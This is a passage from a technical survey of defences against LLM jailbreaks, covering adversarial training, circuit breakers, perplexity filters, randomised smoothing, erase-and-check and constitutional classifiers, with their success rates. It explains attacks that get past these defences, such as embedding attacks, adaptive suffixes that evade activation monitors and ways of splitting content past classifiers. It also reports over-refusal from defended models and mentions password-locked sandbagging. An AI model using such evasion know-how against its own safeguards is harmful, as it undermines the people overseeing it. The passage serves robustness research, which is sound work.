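The improvement on Mistral is substantial, with almost no loss on this measure. On Zephyr, WARDEN roughly halved the success of the attacks, but it also halved the number of harmless commands the model answered. The Llama 3 results are hard to interpret because the attacks were already weak against the original model. GCG succeeded on only 10% of requests to that model and on 22.5% after CAT. In Dékány and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 47.5% of requests to the original model.

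The four attacks were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. None of them rewords each request with a language model, as PAIR does, so the experiments do not test WARDEN against the kind of attack CAT resists least. There is little reason to expect WARDEN to help against such attacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples does not guarantee robustness to attacks that differ substantially from those used in training.

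### The cost in ordinary use

All these methods lower the loss by making refusals more likely, and ordinary users notice when a model refuses too much. MMLU scores again barely change. Llama 3 scored 63.8% before DAT and 63.9% after, while its XSTest score fell from 0.660 to 0.464. CAT gave the same XSTest score as DAT, so DAT's broader protection did not reduce helpfulness further on this model. It did on Qwen2.5 14B, where the XSTest score was 0.748 for the original model, 0.544 after CAT and 0.464 after DAT.

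XSTest scores from different studies are not comparable. Dékány and colleagues put the original Llama 3 at 98.0% and Hu and colleagues at 66.0%, presumably because they scored the replies differently. CAT lowers the score by about 50 points in the first study and 20 in the second.

The loss of helpfulness also varies by chance. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with MixAT three times, changing only the random seed. Each time, at least one attack succeeded on 12.5% of harmful requests, but compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest was 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%. A developer could therefore train several models and keep the most helpful one. One run that started every attack from a rewording complied with 93.6% of the XSTest requests and failed on only 12.5% of harmful ones, though it was somewhat worse than the standard version at refusing plain harmful requests.

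A developer can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. MixAT trains with LoRA, as CAT does, so the developer can use W + λAB instead of W + AB and choose λ. On Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, and values above 1 made the model refuse too much. Hu and colleagues adjusted DAT during training. When they tuned the model to be almost as compliant as the original Llama 3, it resisted generated prompts only about as well as earlier methods, which had done poorly against them.

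The attacks a model trains on affect which harmless requests it refuses. *CHASE* (2026) describes training against an attacker model that learned through reinforcement learning to reword requests without templates. This protected against a wider range of attacks than training on fixed templates did. The trained model also refused harmless requests that involved fiction, role-play or games, which are often used to disguise harmful requests.

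## Circuit breakers and their re-evaluation

Refusal training teaches a model which reply to give, whether or not the training includes attacks. Circuit breakers, a defence from 2024, leave the reply open and disrupt the computation that leads to a harmful one. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, call their version of the method representation rerouting. (Andy Zou also led the 2023 work on GCG.)

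### Two losses

The training needs two sets of text. One holds harmful requests with harmful replies, all written by a model without safety training. The other holds ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous, plus examples of refusals if the model already refuses well. The researchers run each text through the original model and through the model in training, then compare the activations at chosen layers. If h is the original model's activation vector and h′ the new one, the loss on harmful text is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero:

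L_harm = max( 0, (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖) )

The loss on harmless text is the distance between them:

L_keep = ‖h − h′‖

Suppose h is (3, 4). On harmful text, an h′ of (4, 3) has a loss of 24/25, or 0.96. Turning h′ to (4, −3) makes it perpendicular to h and brings the loss to zero, and turning it further doesn't lower the loss. On harmless text, an h′ of (4, 3) has a loss of about 1.41, and the loss is zero only when h′ equals h.

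At step t of T, training lowers

α · (1 − t/2T) · L_harm + α · (t/2T) · L_keep

so all the weight is on rerouting at first, and the two losses count equally by the end. The method uses LoRA, and training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

Unlike refusal training, neither of these losses uses a target reply. L_harm applies to the tokens of both the request and the harmful answer, so it covers states the model reaches midway through an answer. A model that refuses well may not enter those states during training, so Zou and colleagues deleted the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, it tends to drift into incoherent text.

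Unlike CAT, circuit breaker training doesn't search for attacks. Zou and colleagues expect different attacks to lead to the same harmful states, so that disrupting those states stops all of the attacks. But the loss is computed only on the texts in the training set, so it doesn't prevent some other input from leading the model back to its old activations, or to different ones that produce harmful output just as well.

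### The original tests

Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, an open vision-language model. They changed only its language model and left the image encoder and projector as they were. They then used PGD with a radius of 32/255 to find images that made a compliant opening likely, and labelled the replies to 133 harmful requests by hand:

| Model | Compliance without attack | Compliance under PGD |
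|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4% | 91.0% |
| Original, with a prompt asking it to refuse unsafe questions | 12.0% | 96.2% |
| With circuit breakers | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Scores on two tests of ordinary ability changed by half a point or less. The original model complied with most requests even without the attack, so the second row is better evidence that the attack was effective. But the attack's objective was poorly suited to circuit breakers, because PGD optimised only the opening of the reply and circuit breakers are supposed to interrupt what follows. The 14.3% is therefore a lower bound on how effective an image attack can be.

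The tests on text-only models included an embedding attack with the same kind of target. The HarmBench classifier scored the replies, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand. "Direction changed" means that the attacker shifts the activations along a direction associated with refusal:

| Attack | Mistral 7B: original | Mistral 7B: circuit breakers | R2D2 | Llama 3 8B: original | Llama 3 8B: circuit breakers |
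|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 59.9% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Opening of the reply supplied | 95.0% | 4.9% | 46.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Direction changed | 73.7% | 6.2% | 30.7% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 46.3% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

R2D2 did better than circuit breakers only against GCG, the attack it trains on, and when the requests were translated into other languages. One of the largest improvements on Mistral came when the attacker supplied the opening of the reply, which fits the claim that circuit breakers act beyond the first few tokens. Refusals of ordinary requests appeared to rise only slightly. On 500 such requests, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3, while R2D2 refused 10.6%. Models trained on a single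 category of harm were less robust on categories that differed from it.

### The re-evaluation

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, July 2024) reported that a better optimised embedding attack succeeded on 100% of requests to both defended language models. The attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers: Llama 2, Vicuna and a Mistral model that had only been pretrained. Schwinn and Geisler used the same judge as the original evaluation. They found that one of 20 replies it had marked as harmful was harmless, and that three of 20 it had marked as harmless were harmful. Errors by the judge therefore can't explain the result.

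The first test was too weak, and its low success rates were a sign of this. Schwinn and Geisler note that in other areas of machine learning, attacks on continuous inputs should always succeed when the perturbation is unlimited. Fort's measurements suggest the same for language models, since an attacker who can freely choose a few vectors has more than enough control to force a short opening to the model's response. When such an attack succeeds only 9.6% of the time, the most likely explanation is a poor search. Schwinn and Geisler therefore propose embedding attacks as a sanity check, in which researchers who can't break a model even with unlimited perturbations should suspect their attack before they credit the defence.

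The two groups disagree less about the threat. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks unrealistically strong for testing closed models, and Zou and colleagues had described the attack in similar terms. An attack that defeats every model, defended or not, also can't show which model is safer when users can only chat with it. But Zou and colleagues had also made the stronger claim that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful output. The re-evaluation refuted this by showing that the ability remained and that anyone with the weights could use it.

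Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) independently confirmed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that optimised embeddings defeat circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and several activation monitors. However, evading a monitor made a model worse at writing correct database queries.

### Resistance to text attacks

Much of the resistance to standard text attacks has held up. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, tested the released Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. GCG succeeded on 2.9% of requests according to the HarmBench classifier, compared with 31.3% for the original model. With Geisler and colleagues' judge-based reward, GCG succeeded on 13.8%, compared with 52.5% for the original. Many of these successes were of little use to an attacker because the replies began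 to stutter after a while.

Circuit breakers are hard to score because a working one can produce a compliant opening followed by nonsense. Simko and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier often judges such replies by their first words. They ran six versions of an embedding attack on 41 requests and kept the most harmful reply to each. With circuit breakers, 90.2% of these replies counted as successes under HarmBench, but only 29.3% did under StrongReject. For the original model, the rates were 100% and 90.2%. Combining six attempts also raised the HarmBench rate against circuit breakers, since no single version of the attack succeeded more than 54% of the time.

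Circuit breakers are less effective against attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests with an adaptive text attack. In the later study of honeypots, Simko and colleagues retrained circuit breakers and tested them with the text attack that learns by trial and error. By the strictest judge, which counts only usable help, the attack's success rate fell from 66.3% to 12.7% on Llama 3 but only from 60.0% to 44.4% on Qwen3 8B. Circuit breakers therefore still make text attacks harder, but how much depends on the model and the attacker's effort.

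Circuit breakers may also worsen replies to ordinary users more than the first tests suggested. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) retrained circuit breakers and tested them on harmless requests from a benchmark for needless refusals. They found that 77% of replies were incoherent on Llama 3 and 22.1% on Mistral. Requests that only sound harmful might trigger the circuit breaker, and a count of refusal phrases would miss the incoherent replies. It is unclear how far these figures apply to the released models, which performed well on ordinary conversations.

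### Attempts to rebuild the defence

Several groups have kept the idea and changed the loss. RepBend, which Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, introduced, lowers

½ ‖v_safe‖ − a · ‖v_harm‖ − b · S + c · K

Here v_safe and v_harm are the changes in activation on safe and harmful text, and a, b and c are weights. S is the average similarity between the new activations for different harmful requests, and K measures changes in the model's predictions on harmless text. The S term makes the responses to harmful requests more similar, so that the model refuses consistently instead of producing random text.

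The v_harm term rewards distance. In the earlier example, moving from (3, 4) to (−3, −4) is rewarded more than moving to (4, −3), whereas the circuit-breaker loss is the same for both. The reward never levels off, and Simko and colleagues (2025) warn that this can make training diverge unless the developer stops it at the right time.

That paper's own method uses a triplet loss, which compares two distances:

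max( 0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m )

where c is the average new activation for harmful text, d is a distance and m a margin. The loss reaches zero once h′ is closer to c than to its old position h by at least m. A matching term keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from c. In a second version, an attack on the activations during training supplies harder examples. The table gives success rates on Llama 3 8B, with accuracy on school mathematics problems in the last column:

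| Defence | GCG (HarmBench) | Embedding attack (HarmBench) | Embedding attack (StrongReject) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 100% | 90.2% | 75.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 2.9% | 90.2% | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| RepBend | 2.9% | 73.2% | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% | 74.3% |
| Triplet loss with attacks in training | 0% | 75.6% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

Whether RepBend or circuit breakers resists the embedding attack better depends on which of the two judges is used. The triplet loss does better than both defences under either judge, but the attack still elicits output that HarmBench classifies as harmful for about two thirds of requests. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts might raise the attack's success rates, and that their defended Mistral model remained more vulnerable than Llama 3.

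The honeypot study tries to make the remaining failures harmless by steering the model towards honeypots, which are replies that look harmful to an automated judge but contain no usable help. Simko and colleagues train the model to avoid both honeypots and real harmful answers, and add a preference loss that makes honeypots more likely than real harmful answers. With circuit breakers on Qwen3 8B, this cut the share of requests where the text attack obtained usable help from 44.4% to 8.3%, but on Llama 3 the share rose from 12.7% to 20.0%. The researchers had chosen the settings by testing against embedding attacks, where the same Llama 3 model did improve, so success against embedding attacks was an unreliable guide to text attacks.

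AnchorRep is meant to stop suffixes that transfer from other models. It trains a model to give dissimilar activations to harmful prompts that have similar activations in a second, frozen model. Of 2,000 GCG prompts, most of them optimised on other models, at most 1.1% succeeded on any of five defended models. When Wertheizer and colleagues attacked the defended models directly, PGD on the embeddings still succeeded on 40% to 88% of requests to the two largest, which have 14 billion parameters each.

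Rerouting also leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applied rerouting to models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Fixed changes to the activations then no longer unlocked the ability, but the models still had it. The paper reports that deleting the added LoRA matrices undid the rerouting.

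*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined circuit breakers with filtering hazardous biology out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. A model trained on filtered data can still answer a question when the prompt contains a passage with the answer, but circuit breakers impair its ability to use the passage. Fine-tuning the model on harmless encyclopedia text soon undid the circuit breakers but not the filtering. The combination also resisted attacks on the model's activations better than either method alone, but it failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

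### Detecting harmful activations

A developer can also monitor the activations without changing them. Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the same data as their circuit breakers and stopped the reply whenever a probe flagged a token. On Llama 3, the better probe cut the embedding attack's success rate from 80.4% to 12.2%, close to the 9.6% with circuit breakers, but the attacker did not know about the probe.

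Detectors of this kind have done badly against attackers who know about them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested HiddenDetect, which compares activations with a refusal direction. HiddenDetect detected almost nothing under an adaptive attack, which both succeeded and escaped detection on 78% of requests to Llama 2 and 90% of requests to Vicuna. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that adaptive attacks on JBShield's detector succeeded 46.2% of the time on average, although its developers had reported attack success rates as low as 0%.

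Derya and Sunar's replacement measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. This gives a list f of 15 numbers for each prompt, and the detector flags prompts with a large Mahalanobis distance:

D = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

where μ is the average list for normal prompts and Σ describes how the numbers usually vary together. A deviation counts for more if it is in a direction where normal prompts hardly differ. To jailbreak the model, an attacker has to suppress the refusal direction, but to escape detection the 15 numbers must still look normal, and these aims conflict. The best adaptive attack that Derya and Sunar could design succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. That is a stricter test than circuit breakers faced at first, but the defence's own developers designed the attack, as Zou and colleagues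 did in 2024.

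## Filters and randomised inputs as defences

Adversarial training and circuit breakers change a model's weights, but a company that runs a model as a service can also control its inputs and outputs. The simplest protection is to keep the weights private and accept only text. This rules out embedding attacks, and Geisler and colleagues note that it also prevents direct use of their PGD attack on assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An attacker can still optimise a prompt on an open model and try it on the service, with varying success.

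Filters and randomised inputs act on the text going into or out of a model, so they protect it only when it is run as a service. Someone with a downloaded copy can leave these defences out or fine-tune the refusals away, the latter a point made by Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Jain and colleagues therefore regard protection against attackers with full access as an aspiration, and consider it more realistic to defend against attackers who can't see the model's weights or its filters.

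### Perplexity filters

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, and a language model can detect this by measuring how surprising each token is. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, and perplexity comes from the average over all n tokens of the prompt:

log perplexity = −(1/n) · [ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1}) ]

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their surprises are 1.61, 0.69, 2.30 and 0.92, which average 1.38, so the perplexity is e^1.38, or about 4. If every token of a suffix has a probability of 0.0001, the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000. But averaging over a longer prompt can hide the suffix. Sixteen ordinary tokens with an average surprise of 1.38, followed by four such suffix tokens, have a perplexity of only 19. Some filters therefore measure perplexity in short windows and act on the highest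 value.

In September 2023, Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter against GCG on five open models. The plain filter missed at most 1% of the attacked prompts and the windowed filter missed none. But the plain filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues consider that too many to reject, and suggest sending flagged prompts to further checks instead.

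A filter's false alarm rate also depends on the language of the request. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) built a filter from counts of token pairs in a trillion tokens of nominally English text, and set it to accept 99.9% of ordinary text. It flagged one of 300 requests in English, but 29.0% of the same requests in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish.

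An attacker who knows about the filter can search for text that is both effective and fluent. Measurements of what this costs the attack disagree. When Jain and colleagues added perplexity to GCG's objective, the attack lost its effect before it could reliably pass the windowed filter. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), which studies the narrow task of keeping a model from writing the word "purple", reports adaptive suffixes with lower perplexity than natural prompts. Boreiko and colleagues adapted several attacks to their own filter and ran them on ten models, with these average success rates:

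| Attack | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| Random search over a suffix | 89% | 82% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |

Without the adaptation, the filter stopped GCG and the random search almost completely. In a smaller test on Llama 2, it lowered the adapted random search's success rate from 90% to 62% and increased the computation per attack by about half. A filter that used Llama 2's own perplexity gave the same success rate, but the attack needed nearly seven times as much computation as with no filter. Boreiko and colleagues call this protection a false sense of security because it depends on the attacker's computing budget, but Jain and colleagues value any defence that greatly increases the computation an attack needs. A sevenfold increase should deter someone who needs a new suffix for every request more than someone who can reuse one.

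A stricter threshold helps more. When Boreiko and colleagues set the filter to reject 5% of ordinary text, random search succeeded at most about 25% of the time on Llama 2.

None of these results covers PGD. Geisler and colleagues mention that an attacker could add a low-perplexity term to the loss, and they expect the flexible suffix length to help, but they measured neither. Testing the filter against PGD would be informative because Jain and colleagues attribute the filter's strength to the weakness of discrete text search, and PGD searches differently.

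### Voting over altered copies

Changing a few characters in a prompt usually stops an optimised suffix from working but leaves an ordinary request understandable. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence based on this difference. The system makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. A judge marks each reply as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns a reply that agrees with the majority.

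If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability a, independently of the others, the vote defeats it with probability

Σ C(N, t) · a^t · (1 − a)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With a = 0.8, three copies stop the attack 90% of the time and nine copies 98%. With a = 0.4, three copies stop it 35% of the time and nine only 27%. Extra copies help only if a typical altered copy already defeats the attack.

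To calculate a, Robey and colleagues assume that every suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once k or more characters of the suffix have changed. Under this assumption, a depends only on how many of the random changes land in the suffix. The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix.

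Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption rarely holds. On Llama 2, GCG's success after k random replacements in the suffix fell gradually, roughly as

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The attack still succeeds 4.4% of the time after six character changes, and no number of changes brings the rate below 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed, which gives a weaker but more believable guarantee. However, they estimate ε from GCG and PAIR prompts, so the guarantee may not hold for untested attacks. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

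In Robey and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM with more than six copies of each prompt cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. The success rate of PAIR, whose prompts are in ordinary English, fell by only half on Vicuna and GPT-4. The main experiments also included two other suffix attacks but not PGD. Robey and colleagues also adapted GCG to optimise suffixes against a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM, but these suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. The stand-in averaged over tokens rather than whole prompts, so it may not have approximated SmoothLLM well enough to guide the attack.

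The vote needs N times as many model runs, and the typos make answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. One variant uses the altered copies only for the vote and then answers the original prompt, which avoided the loss on a test of instruction following. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the typos with changes that preserve the meaning. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes a version with its own guarantee and reports that it resists adaptive attacks.

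### Deleting parts of the prompt

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, get a firmer guarantee by deleting tokens systematically. Their method, erase-and-check, removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

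Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request. After 20 deletions, only the original request remains. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the suffix cannot help, whatever it contains and however the attacker found it. The guarantee therefore covers suffixes of up to d tokens from PGD as well as GCG, although Kumar and colleagues used only GCG in their attack experiments.

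The filter still has to detect the plain request. Used as a filter, Llama 2 detected 92% of harmful requests, and a small trained classifier detected all 120 in its test set. These detection rates are also guaranteed under attack, unless the attacker rewords the request.

Checking takes more computation when the added text can be elsewhere in the prompt. To guard against a single block at an unknown position, the system must try every starting point and every length. If the added tokens may be scattered, it must try every combination. With the small classifier, checking for up to two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, and up to six took 28 seconds. In the 2025 comparison with GCG, PGD placed text on both sides of the request, which the basic version of erase-and-check does not cover.

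Deletion can also make a harmless prompt look dangerous. "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I kill a" when its last two words are deleted. With d = 20, the system still accepted at least 97% of safe prompts, but ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and real ones may be harder to classify.

Without the deletions, GCG needed only 12 added tokens to make the small classifier miss every harmful prompt. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions detected more than 90% of GCG's prompts, though this faster method has no guarantee. Another variant uses a continuous relaxation for defence. It gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and follows the classifier's gradient to find the tokens to delete.

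In *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023) rely on the model's own refusals instead of a separate filter. They make 20 copies of a prompt, drop 30% of the tokens from each at random, and reject the prompt if the model refuses more than 20% of the copies. This cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98.7% to 10.7%, and the model still answered 98.7% of harmless requests, compared with 99.3% without the defence.

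Their theorem offers much less protection than these results suggest. It requires that

P > t + 1 − D

where t is the share of refusals that triggers a rejection and D is the chance that random dropping removes every token the attacker added. P is the chance of a refusal after random dropping when blank tokens take the place of the attacker's. Since P cannot exceed 1, D must be larger than t. With 30% dropping, D is 0.3 for one added token and less than 0.09 for two, while t is 0.2. In this setting the theorem can therefore cover only a single added token, and GCG usually adds about 20.

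Cao and colleagues tested the defence against GCG and several other attacks, but not PGD. They also tried to adapt GCG by dropping tokens at random during the search, but the search did not converge, possibly because the optimiser was weak rather than because the defence was strong. Adaptive evaluations have generally found filters and randomised defences weaker than their first tests suggested.

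*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) deletes far more. It keeps only k of the prompt's N meaningful tokens and trains the model to judge such fragments. If the attacker has altered R tokens, a random fragment avoids all of them with probability C(N − R, k) / C(N, k). With three of 40 tokens altered, this is 41% for a ten-token fragment and 72% for a four-token fragment. Shorter fragments are more likely to avoid the attacker's changes, but they give the model less text to judge. This guarantee also depends on how many tokens were altered, not on whether PGD or another method found them.

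### Classifiers for prompts and replies

Perplexity filters and random changes to the prompt respond to its form, while classifiers can check the content of both the prompt and the reply. If an optimised suffix makes a model comply, the harmful answer still has to get past the output classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes a system from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that filters both prompts and replies. The researchers wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had language models generate training examples from them, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One classifier reads the prompt, while the other updates its estimate of harm after every token of the reply and stops the reply if the estimate becomes too high.

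An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a model guarded by a prototype filter answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a single method that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to below 5%, but the participants had not attacked this version.

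Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that further testing found ways to split or disguise harmful content so that it escaped classifiers that read prompts and replies separately. Evasion had a price, since two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt, then built a two-stage version that needs less computation. In this version, a smaller classifier screens every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight target questions in enough detail:

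| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 |

At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would have revealed about four vulnerabilities, so finding two is weak evidence of improvement. The two newer systems together had seven, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate, which is stronger evidence. Experts outside the bounty programme still used automated tools and considerable effort to find methods that worked against the two-stage system on all the questions.

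The final system uses a probe on Claude's own activations for the first stage. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computation that the single classifier needed. In 1,700 hours of attacks, no participant found a method that made it answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

Sharma and colleagues say their output classifier mitigates GCG, but the main tests of both systems used human attackers and collections of known techniques, not GCG or PGD. A direct PGD attack on the whole system would need the weights of Claude and the classifiers, so only Anthropic could run one.

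## Measuring robustness with gradient attacks

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it and counting how many attacks succeed. A successful attack proves a weakness, because anyone can read the harmful reply, but a failed one may mean either that no working input exists or that the search missed it.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe the problem in terms of bounds:

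damage an attack finds ≤ worst possible damage ≤ damage a proof allows

Better attacks raise the lower bound on the best possible attack's success rate, and better proofs lower the upper bound. For language models, there is mostly no proven upper bound, since guarantees such as erase-and-check's cover only certain changes to a prompt. Without one, if an attack succeeds on 10% of requests, the best possible attack could succeed on anywhere from 10% to 100%.

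Earlier research on adversarial examples broke more than 50 published defences, often with attacks that already existed when the defences came out. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that outsiders will check defences for language models as thoroughly, because the attacks need so much computation. They recall two simple checks from the earlier work. An attack with a larger budget should do better, and an attack with no limit on its perturbation should always succeed. The first evaluation of circuit breakers failed the second check. That check works for embedding attacks but not for text attacks, which often fail even when they may use any tokens.

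### Gradients that mislead

A defence can stop a gradient search and leave the model as vulnerable as before. Suppose the defence rounds every number in the input to one decimal place before the model receives it. Changing 0.32 to 0.33 then has no effect, because both become 0.3. The gradient of the loss is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. But the harmful inputs still exist, and a larger change, from 0.32 to 0.36, alters what the model receives. An attacker can get a usable gradient by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing it.

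Random noise causes a different problem by changing the gradient from run to run. If four runs give gradients of 0.9, −0.7, 0.5 and −0.3 for the same number, a search that follows each in turn goes back and forth. Their average, 0.1, gives a steadier direction. According to Schwinn and colleagues, a few such principles were enough to break most of the earlier defences.

An embedding attack with no limit on perturbation size broke all the models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained, so uninformative gradients do not explain why those models resist small perturbations.

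Accurate gradients can also lead an attack towards the wrong goal. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) gave several models a harmless request for a blog post and measured the loss on a reply that began with the standard opening for compliance. Many models trained with circuit breakers, CAT or latent adversarial training had extremely high losses, probably because their training data contained similar openings. Because these models had learned to avoid that opening, an attack that aims for it will struggle even if they would comply in other words.

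A programming error in an attack can also make a model seem more robust than it is. Llama 2 begins each reply with a whitespace token that does not show in the text. When Beyer and colleagues left this token out of the target, GCG succeeded on 63% of requests after 250 steps, compared with 91% when they included it.

### Cheap attacks as predictors

Embedding attacks need far less computation than text attacks, so researchers would like to use them to predict how well a model will resist text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues compared the loss from embedding attacks with the loss from GCG, a text attack, on versions of Gemma 2B trained with CAPO. They report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) and suggest that embedding attacks can be a reliable proxy.

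The p-value shows how few models this correlation rests on. The standard test for a correlation r among n models uses

t = r · √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

The reported correlation of 0.99, with a p-value of 0.0075, must come from four versions of one small model. For n = 4, the two-sided p-value is 1 − |r|, so a p-value of 0.0075 means a correlation of 0.9925. The same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.08 with three models and about 0.0008 with five. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.68 to almost 1. Both losses measure the probability of a compliant opening, so the correlation does not show that continuous attacks predict harmful replies.

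In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, with 33 open models and 300 harmful requests. They combined six text attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, for a total of 727 prompts per request. The combined attack succeeded on a request if any of the 727 replies was harmful according to both the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3. They then checked how well three faster tests predicted the combined success rate: making the request directly, supplying the opening of the reply, and running an embedding attack.

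The six attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one GPU, or about six days for all 300 requests to one model. The embedding attack took about five seconds per request, and each of the other two tests took about one second.

Direct requests, the simplest test, came closest to ranking the models in the same order as the combined attacks. Across six model families, their rank correlation with the combined attacks was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests (1 means an identical order). The paper's abstract also reports a linear correlation of 0.87, probably for the embedding attack, since direct requests did not fit a straight line well.

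Direct requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the combined attacks almost always broke. If a model complies with 2% of direct requests, a test with 40 requests has a 45% chance of finding no successes. With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding attack gave a better ranking than direct requests did.

These correlations concern six standard attacks, none designed for a particular defence. A model that resists them but fails against an adaptive attack would therefore look robust in both the low-compute tests and the full evaluation. Most of the models were also small, and many were versions of one another. The low-compute tests seem most useful for choosing among checkpoints during training. When Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 with circuit breakers for different numbers of steps, all three tests broadly tracked the combined success rate. Hu and colleagues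 later used similar tests to decide which of their models to evaluate in full.

### Scoring the whole reply

An attack can achieve its usual objective, making a compliant opening likely, and still not produce a harmful reply. On Gemma 1.1 7B, Geisler and colleagues found a GCG suffix that made the compliant opening more than 60% likely, but the model continued harmlessly. A model with circuit breakers may follow the opening with nonsense. Even a perfect optimiser could fail with such an objective, since a lower loss does not always make a harmful reply more likely.

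Their alternative uses REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, to maximise the average score that a judge gives to whole replies:

Σ P(y | x) · h(y), summed over all possible replies y

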